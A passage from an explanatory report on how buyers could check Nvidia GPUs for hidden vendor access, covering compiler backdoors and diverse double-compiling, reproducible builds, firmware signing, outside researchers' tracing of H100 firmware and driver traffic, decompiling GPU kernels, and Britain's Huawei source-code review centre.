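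The attack is fairly easy to build and has been used in practice. In 2023, the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it in an emulator of 1970s Unix. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), he reports that it came to 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and he built a working modern version for the Go compiler. Thompson had tried his version on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody detected it, but the accounts Cox collected agree that the group noticed its compiler growing each time it compiled itself. Thompson attributed the growth to a bug in his code. The group eventually had a clean compiler again, apparently without figuring out what had been wrong. According to Wheeler, a virus called Induc spread in 2009 by infecting Delphi compilers, which then infected every program they produced.

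Nvidia wouldn't need such a trick for software that it ships already compiled, because it could compile something other than the source it published. The trick matters when owners do their own compiling. Someone who builds the open kernel-mode driver with GCC, a widely used free compiler, depends on a tool that Nvidia doesn't control. But Nvidia's closed user-mode driver, which compiles PTX kernels, could in principle recognize a matrix multiplication and alter it without any change to the kernel's source, though it hasn't been shown to do so.

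### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler's dissertation develops a way to catch Thompson's attack by using a second compiler that has no connection to the suspect one. The programmer Henry Spencer had sketched the idea in 1998, and Wheeler calls it diverse double-compiling.

Call the suspect compiler A. The tester needs its source, *s*(A), and the source of the "parent" compiler that supposedly built it, *s*(P). The two are often the same, since many compilers are built with themselves. The tester also chooses an unrelated compiler, T, and then:

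1. compiles *s*(P) with T, which gives a new copy of the parent compiler;
2. compiles *s*(A) with that new copy;
3. compares the result with A, bit by bit.

The copy from step 1 will differ from the original parent because T produces different machine code, but it should behave the same way because both come from the same source. Given *s*(A), both should therefore produce exactly the same output. If A contains Thompson's lines and T doesn't put them back, step 2 produces a clean compiler and the comparison fails. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which the method caught.

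The assumptions are fairly mild. T has to handle every language feature that *s*(P) uses, but it can be slow and can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. The tester also needs a trustworthy machine and a trustworthy way to compare files. Unusually for computer security, the defender has the advantage. An attacker would have to corrupt, in advance and in the same way, every compiler that a tester might choose, and a tester could write a new one in secret.

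A match shows only that the binary contains nothing missing from the source, so somebody still has to read the source. An outsider can't apply the method to Nvidia's PTX compiler because its source isn't public. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organization could run the test on a vendor's private source and publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved file, so that owners could check their own copies against it.

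Reproducible builds apply the same bit-by-bit comparison to ordinary programs. The publisher records the exact source, compiler version and settings, and anyone who repeats the build should get an identical file. This is the most direct way to show that two binaries are equivalent. Reviewers of signed firmware have to exclude the signature from the comparison, because only the vendor can produce it.

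A build is reproducible only if nothing in the process varies, but small things often do, such as the time of day or the name of a folder. Wheeler had trouble recreating the copy of GCC in the Fedora version of Linux, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind it. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted file and the comparison succeeds, so Wheeler's test is needed as well. The comparison also helps only if somebody does it, and Cox observes that "approximately no one" checks whether the binaries of open-source systems like Linux match their source.

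### Deliberate flaws that look like accidents

Even when reviewers have the right source and find a flaw, they may be unable to tell whether it is deliberate. Thompson made this point about his own code. A compiler's mistranslation of a program is a "bug" if it is accidental and a "Trojan horse" if it is deliberate, but the code could be identical in both cases.

In 2003 an unknown person tried to insert two lines into the Linux kernel that seemed to check whether a user was the administrator. In C, two equals signs compare values and a single one sets a value. The new code had one where a reader would expect two, so it made the user the administrator instead of checking. Programmers often make this mistake by accident. According to Wheeler, the attempt was exposed when the project's change-tracking tools detected a discrepancy. Reviewers suspected an attack because of how the lines had arrived,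 and they might have taken the same lines from a regular contributor for a careless mistake.

Wheeler points out that an attacker has good reason to imitate common mistakes, because it is easy to deny that they were deliberate. The attacker can also run the same analysis tools as the defenders and adjust the flaw until none of them detects it. Defenders can make this harder by automatically reformatting the code before review, banning confusing constructions, and using languages that prevent the most common mistakes. SPARK is useful even when it proves only the absence of run-time errors, because a vendor can't then disguise a backdoor as an accidental overflow.

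Even when a feature is plainly deliberate, its purpose can be disputed. Around 1994, a developer at the software company Borland added an account to the InterBase database with the name "politically" and the password "correct". The account gave complete control, was undocumented, and could not be changed by normal means. Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase but left before this happened, believed the account was only meant to let one part of the database communicate with another. It was a backdoor whatever the motive, because someone added it on purpose and nobody told the customers.

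Motive matters less to a cluster's owner than it would to a court, because a vendor that knows about an accidental flaw and delays fixing it has the same access as one that planted it. Inspectors can therefore defend their findings more easily if they report what a flaw allows and leave intent to people who can read emails and change records and question witnesses.

### The chain of evidence

To conclude that a GPU gives its vendor no hidden access, an inspector needs an unbroken series of findings, from the description of what the chip should do to the chip in the rack:

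| Link | Evidence required | What the vendor could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A complete description of permitted behavior, which the owner has read and accepted | Include the access as a feature |
| Source code | A proof or exhaustive review showing that the code does what the specification says and nothing more | Hide a trigger in the source |
| Compiled binary | A reproducible build, using a compiler that has passed a test like Wheeler's | Compile different source |
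| Running firmware | A trustworthy report of which code the chip has loaded | Run other code and report the approved version |
| Silicon | The design files, and physical evidence that the delivered chips match them | Build the access into the circuits |
| Updates | All of the above again for each new version | Add the access after the inspection |

The conclusion holds only if every link holds, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose inspectors are 99% confident in each of five links, and the links are independent. The probability that all five hold is 0.99^5, or about 95%. If the inspectors know nothing about the sixth, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. More work on the first five could raise the upper limit to 100%, but the inspectors would still know nothing about the sixth.

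Even if a government proves that the GSP's source code matches a sensible specification, it still has to show that the GPU runs that code. It first needs to compile the source into the file that Nvidia ships, because otherwise the proof is about a program that may not be on any GPU. It then needs evidence that the chip is running that file. Attestation is supposed to provide this, but the report comes from the vendor's own circuits and keys, so the evidence about the firmware is only as good as the evidence that the silicon can be trusted.

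The chips are the hardest part to verify. Wheeler considered extending his method to them and found that even the comparison step is a problem. The method checks whether two files are identical, but two good chips of the same design have small physical differences, so an inspector would need electron microscopes and a judgment about which differences matter. Chip designers often buy finished blocks of circuitry under contracts that forbid them to see the details, and factories alter layouts in ways they don't disclose. Nvidia itself might therefore be unable to supply complete evidence about its own chips. Even if one chip passes inspection, that is little evidence about the next one made.

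Each of the GPU's control processors needs its own chain, and so do the management controller and the network cards.

A partial chain still helps a buyer who wants deterrence rather than proof. If Nvidia published firmware source with reproducible builds, anyone at the company who wanted hidden access would have to write it in code that outsiders could read, disguise it as a bug, or build it into the circuits, which must be planned years ahead and can't be changed after the sale.

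### Updates after the inspection

Even if an inspector somehow completed the chain, Nvidia holds the signing key and could later issue different firmware that the chip would also accept. A government could order Nvidia to do this after a sale made in good faith, or a thief could steal the key and sign the firmware instead.

A malicious update can also be temporary. Wheeler describes how an attacker could put hidden code into one version of a compiler's source, let it copy itself into the binary, and remove it from the next version's source. Someone who reviews only every second release could miss it. Malicious firmware could also do its damage and then be removed by the next update, so an owner should at least keep a copy of every version that has run.

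One remedy is to pin the firmware, which means recording the hash of the inspected version and refusing to load any other. This is practical for GSP firmware because the file is on the owner's disk and the kernel-mode driver passes it to the GPU. An owner who compiles that driver can make it check the hash first. The check covers only firmware loaded through the driver, so the owner also has to block other routes, such as the management controller. Replacement parts are another gap because they may arrive with newer firmware already stored on them.

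An owner who pins a version misses security fixes. They also give up new features and perhaps support for new hardware, because a new driver needs its matching firmware. Pinning also preserves any trigger already in that version.

With a countersignature, the chip would run new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner had signed it. Neither Nvidia nor a thief with Nvidia's key could then replace the firmware alone. The owner could still accept security fixes after reviewing them, so countersigning is better than pinning for a cluster that has to last five years.

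How much protection a countersignature gives depends on whether the host's software or the chip checks it. If the host's software does, countersigning is just a more flexible kind of pinning, with the same gaps. If the chip does, the hardware has to store the owner's public key, and boot code that the vendor wrote has to refuse firmware without the matching signature. This protects well against a vendor that was honest when it made the chip and came under pressure later, but a vendor that planned its access from the start could include an exception.

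The owner also needs some basis for signing. With source code and a reproducible build, reviewers can read only the changes since the last approved version, which might take days instead of months. An owner who receives only an encrypted file can choose when to install it, or wait to see what happens to other customers, but cannot judge its contents.

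## What outside researchers found by dissecting Nvidia's software

In 2026 two research teams modified Nvidia's public kernel-mode driver to record what the closed firmware and user-mode driver were doing, and several others found better ways to read Nvidia's compute kernels.

### The processors inside an H100

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented a study of the H100's confidential-computing mode at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. This mode encrypts data traveling between the GPU and a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own encrypted memory). A company that rents GPUs could use it to keep its model secret from the cloud provider.

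The team looked for leaks to a hostile host, meaning a server whose operator or operating system is working against the customer. They assumed the GPU and Nvidia's firmware were trustworthy and didn't look for a vendor backdoor, so the fact that they reported none isn't evidence that none exists. The study is useful to an inspector because the team had to work out what closed firmware does without seeing its code.

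The researchers added logging to two open-source drivers, the kernel-mode driver and a companion that manages memory shared by the main processor and the GPU. They couldn't edit the closed user-mode driver, so they recorded its calls to OpenSSL, a public encryption library, by giving it a modified copy. They then compared their logs with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software could assign only one to a protected virtual machine, so the results describe a single GPU.

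| Part of the GPU | What it appears to do |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early, checks the signature on the GSP's firmware and launches it |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Starts and manages the rest of the chip, and agrees on encryption keys with the kernel-mode driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, signs attestation reports and erases freed memory |
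| Copy engines | Move data in and out of GPU memory, encrypting or decrypting it on the way |

It is unclear whether the FSP or SEC2 sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. Nvidia assigned both jobs to the FSP in a 2023 talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine the answer from outside the chip, and they considered it unimportant because their threat model trusts both processors. It matters more to an owner who distrusts Nvidia, because that owner doesn't know which processor's firmware produces the attestation report.

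### How signed firmware gets onto the chip

An Nvidia engineer gave the boot order on the company's forum. Some boards have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that starts first. The FSP follows, then the GSP, then SEC2. Where the Microchip part is present, both it and the FSP's fixed boot code check the FSP's firmware before it runs. Gu and colleagues then traced how the GSP starts on an H100:

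1. The kernel-mode driver unpacks two firmware images that come with the driver release, a small first stage and a much more capable main program. It puts them in ordinary system memory.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the first stage, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first stage, verifies its signature and lets it run.
4. The first stage reserves memory on the GPU, copies the main program into it and verifies that program.
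5. The first stage points the GSP to the start of the main program, which then takes over management of the chip.

The driver carries out the first two steps in public code. An owner can read that code, log what it does, and save both images or check their hashes just before they enter the GPU. The team couldn't watch the remaining steps, which happen inside the GPU, or see how the GSP starts SEC2.

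A hash check in the driver doesn't cover the FSP's own firmware, because the FSP is already running when the driver first contacts it. The owner has to find and check that firmware separately. An inspector also can't assume that an analysis of the H100's boot sequence applies to its successors, because code in the kernel-mode driver suggests that SEC2, instead of the FSP, can start the GSP on Blackwell chips.

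### Four million register reads

Software sets and checks a GPU's state through control registers, small storage locations that appear as addresses in the host's memory. On the H100, the main block of these addresses covers 16 megabytes. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole block in 4,194,304 steps of four bytes each. They ran it with the GPU in normal mode and again in confidential mode.

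| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In confidential mode, a firewall hides most registers from the host by returning zero, so a zero may mean that the register is hidden, that it holds zero or that no register exists at that address. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of the registers do, and the team asked the company to explain why 1,042 registers need to stay visible.

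A GPU's confidential mode protects the customer's data from the host, but it also hides about 330,000 locations that return a value in normal mode. An owner who controls the whole server is therefore better off scanning in normal mode. Even then, the scan can't reveal what happens when someone writes to a register, or find registers that only the GPU's internal processors can reach.

The team also recorded the commands that the kernel-mode driver sends to the GSP. Nvidia's software development kit contains codes for 1,588 types of command, and the researchers used these to label their log. An owner could do the same and investigate any command whose code isn't on the list. But if the GSP's firmware also accepts a secret command, the log won't show it until the driver sends it, and will never show it if it arrives by a route that bypasses the driver.

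### Six paths between the processor and the GPU

Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, and checked how well confidential mode protects each.

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | It can't read the contents, but it can read the queue's headers and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
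| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the kernel-mode driver reads from or writes to the GPU | Timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Encrypted reports of failed memory accesses | It can see when the GPU logs a new fault, which is a low risk |
| Unified memory | Commands that move data and update address tables | It can read and alter parts of SEC2's queue, though SEC2 should reject altered commands |
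| Memory scrubbing | Signed orders to erase freed memory | It can read the orders and tamper with the completion signal |
| CUDA | Training data, model weights, compute kernels and their launch commands | Unknown |

For the second path, the team logged all 4,394 transfers during the life of one virtual machine, 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer, so an observer could tell them apart by timing them. The leak in the first path is easier to exploit. A table in shared memory lists the addresses of the queue's parts, and its first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can therefore find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address.

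The team reported its findings to Nvidia. They are ordinary security weaknesses, and none of them suggests deliberate vendor access.

The researchers couldn't assess the CUDA path, which carries nearly everything of value in a training run. They could see from the OpenSSL log which encryption keys the user-mode driver requested, but that driver and the CUDA software above it are closed-source. They described how Nvidia ought to protect this traffic and labelled that part "reasoned speculation".

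### Recording what the closed driver sends

In April 2026, Yan and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada published a way to see much of this traffic. They wanted to explain the performance of CUDA programs, not to study security, but their method gives an inspector a complete record of the commands that the user-mode driver submits to the GPU.

Because the user-mode driver rings the GPU's doorbell directly, the operating system normally doesn't see the commands. The researchers changed the public code that maps the doorbell into the application's memory. Their version supplies an ordinary page of memory in place of the doorbell and sets a hardware watchpoint on it, a processor feature that interrupts a program when it writes to a chosen address. Each submission then goes as follows:

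1. The user-mode driver puts its commands in a buffer, adds an entry to the queue and writes a queue number to the substitute doorbell.
2. The watchpoint pauses the driver and starts the researchers' code.
3. That code uses the queue number to find the newest entry. If the queue starts at address *b* and its write position is *n*, the entry is at *b* + 8(*n* − 1), because each entry takes eight bytes.
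4. The entry gives the address and length of the command buffer. The code copies the commands and decodes them with definitions from Nvidia's public driver.
5. The code writes the queue number to the real doorbell, and the GPU starts work.

The pause makes the record complete. Earlier researchers sampled GPU registers at intervals, which can miss commands or read a buffer before it is fully written.

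In one example, a program asked CUDA to copy 64 megabytes. The user-mode driver turned this into fifteen four-byte entries, which included the source and destination addresses, the length and the settings for the copy engine. An inspector could compare a record like this with what the application requested. The inspector would need an explanation for any copy to memory that the application never allocated, any extra compute kernel and any submission that no request accounts for.

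The record could also help confirm which compute kernels reach the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the user-mode driver loads a kernel by having a copy engine move the kernel's machine code into GPU memory. An inspector could look for that copy in the record, save the bytes and compare them with the file that reviewers read. Yan and colleagues didn't try this, but their record contains the addresses needed to do it.

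They tested an A40, a generation older than the H100. They say submission works the same way across generations and only the command definitions need changing. In confidential mode, the commands may be encrypted by the time they reach the queue. The kernel-mode driver supplies the keys, so an owner who compiles that driver should in principle be able to decrypt the commands. Neither team tried this.

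Many of the decoded commands are still obscure. The researchers studied CUDA graphs, which let a program prepare a series of compute kernels and launch them together. Some of the commands used internal Nvidia terms with no public explanation, so the researchers measured their size instead of trying to interpret them. Launching a graph of 2,000 kernels took 45,476 bytes of commands with CUDA 11.8, but only 2,216 bytes with CUDA 13.0, or about one byte per kernel. That is too little data to describe 2,000 kernels, so the GPU must have received most of the information earlier. An inspector would therefore need to record the whole session, including when the program prepares the graph.

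A hostile user-mode driver could also try to evade the recorder. It could measure the delay caused by the pause and behave normally when it detects one. The command buffer is in ordinary host memory, so another part of the same program might change the commands after the recorder copies them and before the GPU reads them. The researchers had no reason to defend against either trick, but someone using their method to look for a backdoor would have to.

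Even a perfect recorder captures only the commands that the user-mode driver sends to the GPU, and firmware can act without a command. The GSP's firmware could shut the chip down a set number of days after installation, or read GPU memory and pass it to a network card. The command record would show no sign of either until the chip stopped working. The log of commands to the GSP has the same limit, since it contains only the requests and whatever replies the firmware sends.

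### Reading closed compute kernels

Compute kernels are easier to inspect than firmware because the owner has the machine code and can run it under a debugger. The main obstacle is the lack of documentation. Nvidia publishes a specification for the intermediate language PTX but not for SASS, the machine code its GPUs run, as *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) points out. Nvidia's manual lists the SASS instructions with a few words about each.

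Researchers therefore have to find out what instructions do by testing them. In *NVLift* (2026), Wan, Tan and Tian paused a program just before an instruction, put known numbers in its registers, ran that one instruction and checked what had changed. They used the results to translate, or "lift", SASS into LLVM IR, a well-documented intermediate language that many security tools can analyze. Their tool handled 47 instructions on Turing, a GPU generation from 2018. These made up 88% of the instructions in popular Nvidia libraries, but the team lifted only eleven compute kernels and confirmed that five behaved correctly.

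Two months later, *CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lifted 11,977 kernels, including closed ones from cuBLAS and cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks. To check the translations, the researchers compiled the lifted code for an ordinary processor and compared its output with the original's. They could test 3,584 kernels this way, because the others either had no observable output or crashed on the artificial inputs. Of those tested, 3,452 (96.3%) passed.

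If a kernel passes the test, its translation is probably reliable. Passing doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original, because a correct translation would include any hidden trigger. But an inspector can search the lifted code for a trigger, for example by listing every comparison with a fixed number and checking what each one is for.

That search would turn up a lot of strange but harmless code. In one case, Nvidia's compiler used a floating-point instruction to store the number 0.000000238 because the same bits also represent the integer 4, which the program needed. Zhao and colleagues found more than 1.5 million places where a kernel treated a value as a different type from its original one. They also describe a matrix instruction on the H100 that lists four registers but uses 164. Without tools that recognize the compiler's usual patterns, reviewers would spend all their time on false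 alarms.

The inspector also has to decide whether to trust Nvidia's disassembler. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, found that it sometimes prints the same text for different instructions. In a library for the Rubin generation, for instance, it leaves out a modifier that one bit of the instruction encodes, so someone who read only the printed text would miss the difference.

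Gai found a way to detect these omissions. Each SASS instruction is a word of 128 bits, *y*. The operands, such as register numbers, can be written as a row of bits, φ(*x*), with a 1 at the front. For instructions of the same form, Gai assumes that

*y* = φ(*x*)*W*

where *W* is an unknown table of zeros and ones, and addition follows the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Each 1 in φ(*x*) selects a row of *W*, and adding the selected rows gives the instruction. If two instructions differ only in the lowest bit of one register number, then adding their words together gives the row of *W* for that bit. An instruction with five operand values of 64 bits each has 1 + 5 × 64 = 321 bits in φ(*x*), so *W* has 321 rows.

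With enough pairs of printed text and original machine code, a computer can solve for the parts of *W* it needs. If the same text appears with two different machine-code words, the equations contradict each other, and the text must be missing something. Gai found 5,830 contradictions in about 25 million Blackwell instructions. Three corrections to how the program interpreted the text removed all of them.

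Gai then used the solved tables to turn disassembled text back into machine code. The test covered 3,225 files, many of them from cuBLAS and cuDNN, and all 3.4 billion bytes of executable code matched the originals. The program needed the original bits to restore a few details that the disassembler hides. With those restored, a reviewer can be confident that the text accounts for all the code in the file, but still has to work out what the code does.

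PNF Software sells a disassembler and an experimental decompiler for Nvidia chips from Volta to Blackwell, which it describes in *Reversing Nvidia GPU's SASS code*. *Warpline* (2026) explains how engineers can insert measuring code directly into a finished kernel, which lets them observe closed kernels as they run. None of these projects set out to look for backdoors in cuBLAS, but such a review seems much more practical than it did a year or two ago. A company that tried it would still have to deal with Nvidia's licence, which bans reverse engineering.

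On Blackwell, the machine code on disk may not be exactly what runs. *Capsule Mercury & Finalization*, part of an unofficial guide to Nvidia's assembler, describes a file format that is now the default for these chips. The format stores the machine code along with the information the driver needs to adapt it to a particular chip when the program loads. Gai found sections that fit this description alongside all 30,491 pieces of executable code in the Blackwell files. The driver may have nothing to change if the code was compiled for that chip, but an inspector can't assume this, which is a good reason to capture the machine code on its way into the GPU.

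### Replacing the closed kernels

An owner who doesn't want to review all of cuBLAS can try to replace it with open-source code. CUTLASS provides templates for matrix multiplication, and Triton, a language for writing compute kernels, can handle many other operations. This leaves much less code to read, because a training run uses far fewer kernels than cuBLAS contains. Replacing cuBLAS takes engineering work, though, because Nvidia has spent years tuning it for each chip.

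Open source kernels usually still pass through a closed-source Nvidia program. Compilers such as Triton's produce PTX, which Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, turns into SASS. According to *Warpline*, ptxas selects the final instructions, sets their order and assigns registers. It could therefore alter a kernel the way Thompson's compiler altered the Unix login program.

Even companies that build alternatives to Nvidia's software rely on this step. Modular makes the programming language Mojo and MAX, a system for running AI models. Its software normally uses a compiler library from Nvidia, but owners of older hardware can have it use ptxas instead, according to *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*. Modular's software also needs Nvidia's closed user-mode driver to communicate with the GPU.

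NAK, an open compiler in the Mesa graphics project, produces Nvidia machine code without ptxas, and its developers compare its instruction encodings with Nvidia's disassembler, according to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*. But NAK serves graphics drivers and can't simply take over compiling CUDA training code. Gai's assembler supports recent data-center chips, but it can't replace ptxas until someone adds a way to work out the timing and dependency settings that each instruction needs.

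A more practical option is to compile the kernels with ptxas and check its output. The owner has the source, PTX and machine code for each kernel, so reviewers know what the machine code is supposed to do. They can lift it and compare it with the PTX, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar cuBLAS kernel contains anything it shouldn't. AI models may be able to do some of this comparison.

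The owner should then store the approved machine code and its hash, and make sure the application uses that file. The driver compiles PTX at run time only if it finds no machine code for the chip, so including the right machine code without the PTX prevents an unreviewed compilation. For Blackwell, the unofficial guide lists a ptxas setting that produces plain machine code instead of the new format. The closed user-mode driver still loads the kernel, so the owner needs something like the command recorder to confirm that it loads the approved one.

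### What open drivers and other vendors leave closed

Linux developers are writing their own open drivers for Nvidia GPUs, but these don't replace the firmware. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes a new driver that starts the GSP and then controls the GPU through the GSP's command queue. Collabora's *Introducing NVK*, which announces an open graphics driver, explains that from the Turing generation onward, the GSP's firmware contains what is needed to bring up the GPU and loads the firmware for the chip's other parts. Open drivers can use the same firmware as Nvidia's own driver and so avoid many unexplained bugs.

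An owner who switches to Nova therefore still runs the same closed, signed code on the GSP. Nova replaces the kernel-mode driver, whose source Nvidia already publishes, so the switch does little to make the system easier to inspect. However, people outside Nvidia write and review Nova.

Other makers of AI chips publish different parts of their software. As of 2026, the main differences are roughly these:

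| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei Ascend | Tenstorrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode driver | Open | Open, included in Linux | Partly open | Open |
| User-mode software that controls the chip | Closed | Open | Partly open | Open |
| Libraries of compute kernels | Mostly closed | Mostly open | Largely open | Open |
| Compiler that produces machine code | Closed | Open | Closed, with public interfaces | Open |
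| Firmware | Closed | Mostly closed | Closed | Partly open |

AMD's software above the firmware is much easier to inspect from source than Nvidia's. AMD's compiler is part of the public LLVM project, and the company publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets. An owner can compile most of the software from source and check the resulting machine code against those manuals. AMD's GPUs still load signed firmware whose source isn't public, though that firmware probably does less than Nvidia's.

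Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's in China, has recently become more open about its software. In September 2025 it promised to publish most of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, by the end of that year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, which is similar in role to PTX, it promised only open interfaces. Buyers of Ascend chips would therefore face much the same problem that Nvidia's buyers face with ptxas. Huawei's firmware is also closed.

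Tenstorrent, a smaller company that designs AI chips around RISC-V processors, publishes the most of the four. Its drivers, compilers and compute kernels are open source, as is much of the firmware for its recent Blackhole cards, although some pieces come only as binaries. An inspector could read parts of its system that they could not read on an Nvidia GPU. But Tenstorrent's chips have a very small share of the training market and may not be a realistic substitute for a buyer who needs tens of thousands of fast GPUs.

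## What government and third-party source reviews achieved

Outside researchers can now read many of Nvidia's compute kernels and record its driver's commands, but they have learned much less about its firmware. A vendor could fill that gap by showing reviewers the source code. The best-documented attempt involves phone networks, not GPUs. Starting in 2010, British analysts examined Huawei's source code in a center the company paid for, and a government-led board published annual reports on their work.

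### Huawei's evaluation center

Huawei became a major supplier to British phone companies after it won part of a large upgrade of BT's network in 2004. In 2010, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to address the government's security concerns. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* describes an unusual arrangement in which Huawei owned the center and paid all its costs, but the center's main duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over GCHQ's role. A GCHQ official chaired the Oversight Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the board hired Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the center's work, and the auditors found mostly minor problems, such as late deliveries of equipment.

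The center had 25 employees at the end of 2014 and 39 five years later. They had to be British nationals and pass the same vetting as intelligence officers, which typically took six months. Some recruits resigned when asked to fill in the security questionnaire. Such a small team couldn't read all of Huawei's code by hand, so it wrote its own tools. Some tools traced untrusted data through a program, and others identified which inputs would reach each part of the code.

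The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre was not receiving all the code when the UK's National Security Adviser reviewed it in 2013 and called it the best way to keep "complete access to Huawei products, codes and engineers".

### Eight years to match eight builds

The center first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011, but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and build environments, and it finished sending them the next year, ahead of schedule. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the old one. The published reports contain no accusation that Huawei hid anything, but the analysts had spent years reviewing incomplete source. They might have learned this much later if they had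 only read the code without trying to build it.

Even with all the source code, by 2018 Huawei and the center had managed to repeatedly build only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, and match the released version. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software their networks didn't have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the other products were difficult. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines that still held files from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source, and others behaved differently depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number had different contents. The NCSC and the center doubted that matching products one at a time was worth continuing and wanted Huawei to rebuild its whole process.

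By the end of 2019 the center had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised to provide binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match still required a special project instead of coming routinely from Huawei's build process.

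The British test was less strict than requiring a reproducible build. The center's binary had to be equivalent to Huawei's, but it could differ in ways the analysts could explain. The board also warned that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

### What the analysts found

The center reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were serious and basic, such as default passwords and code that let a message from the public network overwrite the equipment's memory.

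A 2018 review compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The newer version had six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's coding rules required developers to copy memory with a "safe" function that checks whether the data will fit. The same review found that some developers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that ignored the size limit and called the ordinary, unsafe one. A reviewer who saw the name in the code would assume that the check was there. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

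Patches also needed review. In 2019 the center found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes to the network. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch included a new command that turned off some of the product's other defenses.

The NCSC said it did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and the board has published no finding of a deliberate backdoor. This is modest evidence that Huawei hadn't planted an obvious backdoor in the products the center examined, but it is little evidence against a well-disguised one. A vendor with that many vulnerabilities in its code also has little need to add a backdoor, because it could exploit the existing flaws.

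### Why the assurance was limited

The board's job was to advise on whether Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment, and it never certified that the equipment had no backdoor. Its conclusions became weaker as the center learned more:

| Report | Staff at end of year reviewed | Products evaluated | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25 | 5 | Not shown | Risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" |
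| 2018 | Not given | 27 | One product | "Only limited assurance" that all risks "have been sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2019 | 38 | 39 | Checks of pilot products unfinished | "Limited assurance" that all risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term" |
| 2020 | 39 | 42 | Eight builds | Same as 2019 |
| 2021 | 39 | 24 | Eight builds | "No overall improvement" in software quality |

The board's 2017 report still used the confident wording of 2015. By 2018, the board knew that the center had been reading only part of the source code and couldn't link it to the software in use, so its earlier confidence had been partly misplaced. There is no sign that Huawei's products became worse that year.

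The 2018 report praises Huawei for providing access and information when asked. But the analysts still couldn't link the source code to the binaries, because Huawei's own engineers were unable to produce that link. The board could describe the defects and press for repairs, but it had no control over Huawei's software development. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC said it had seen no credible plan for the money.

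The amount of code was another problem. Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which differed so much that the center had to analyze each one. Huawei said they all belonged to a global product line but gave the NCSC no evidence of this, so the center couldn't rely on reviews done in other countries.

US sanctions then led Huawei to begin replacing American components, and the center expected to need more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence. The sanctions also covered the center as part of Huawei UK, which made it harder to buy testing tools, so Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020. The government had already decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* explains that the NCSC doubted it could provide enough assurance for some of the redesigned products.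 A review of Nvidia's code could face the same problem if a new export rule forced the company to redesign a chip.

The 2021 report also mentions that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the center examined. Outsiders couldn't judge the coverage because the government treated the list of evaluated equipment as commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*.

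City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the government had not published a Huawei oversight report since 2021. The government has since closed the oversight committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The public therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence.

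### Reading rooms at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Since 2003, Microsoft's Government Security Program has let governments, including China's and Russia's, read the source code of Windows and other products. Microsoft later opened "transparency centers" where officials can study code in a secure room but can't take a copy away.

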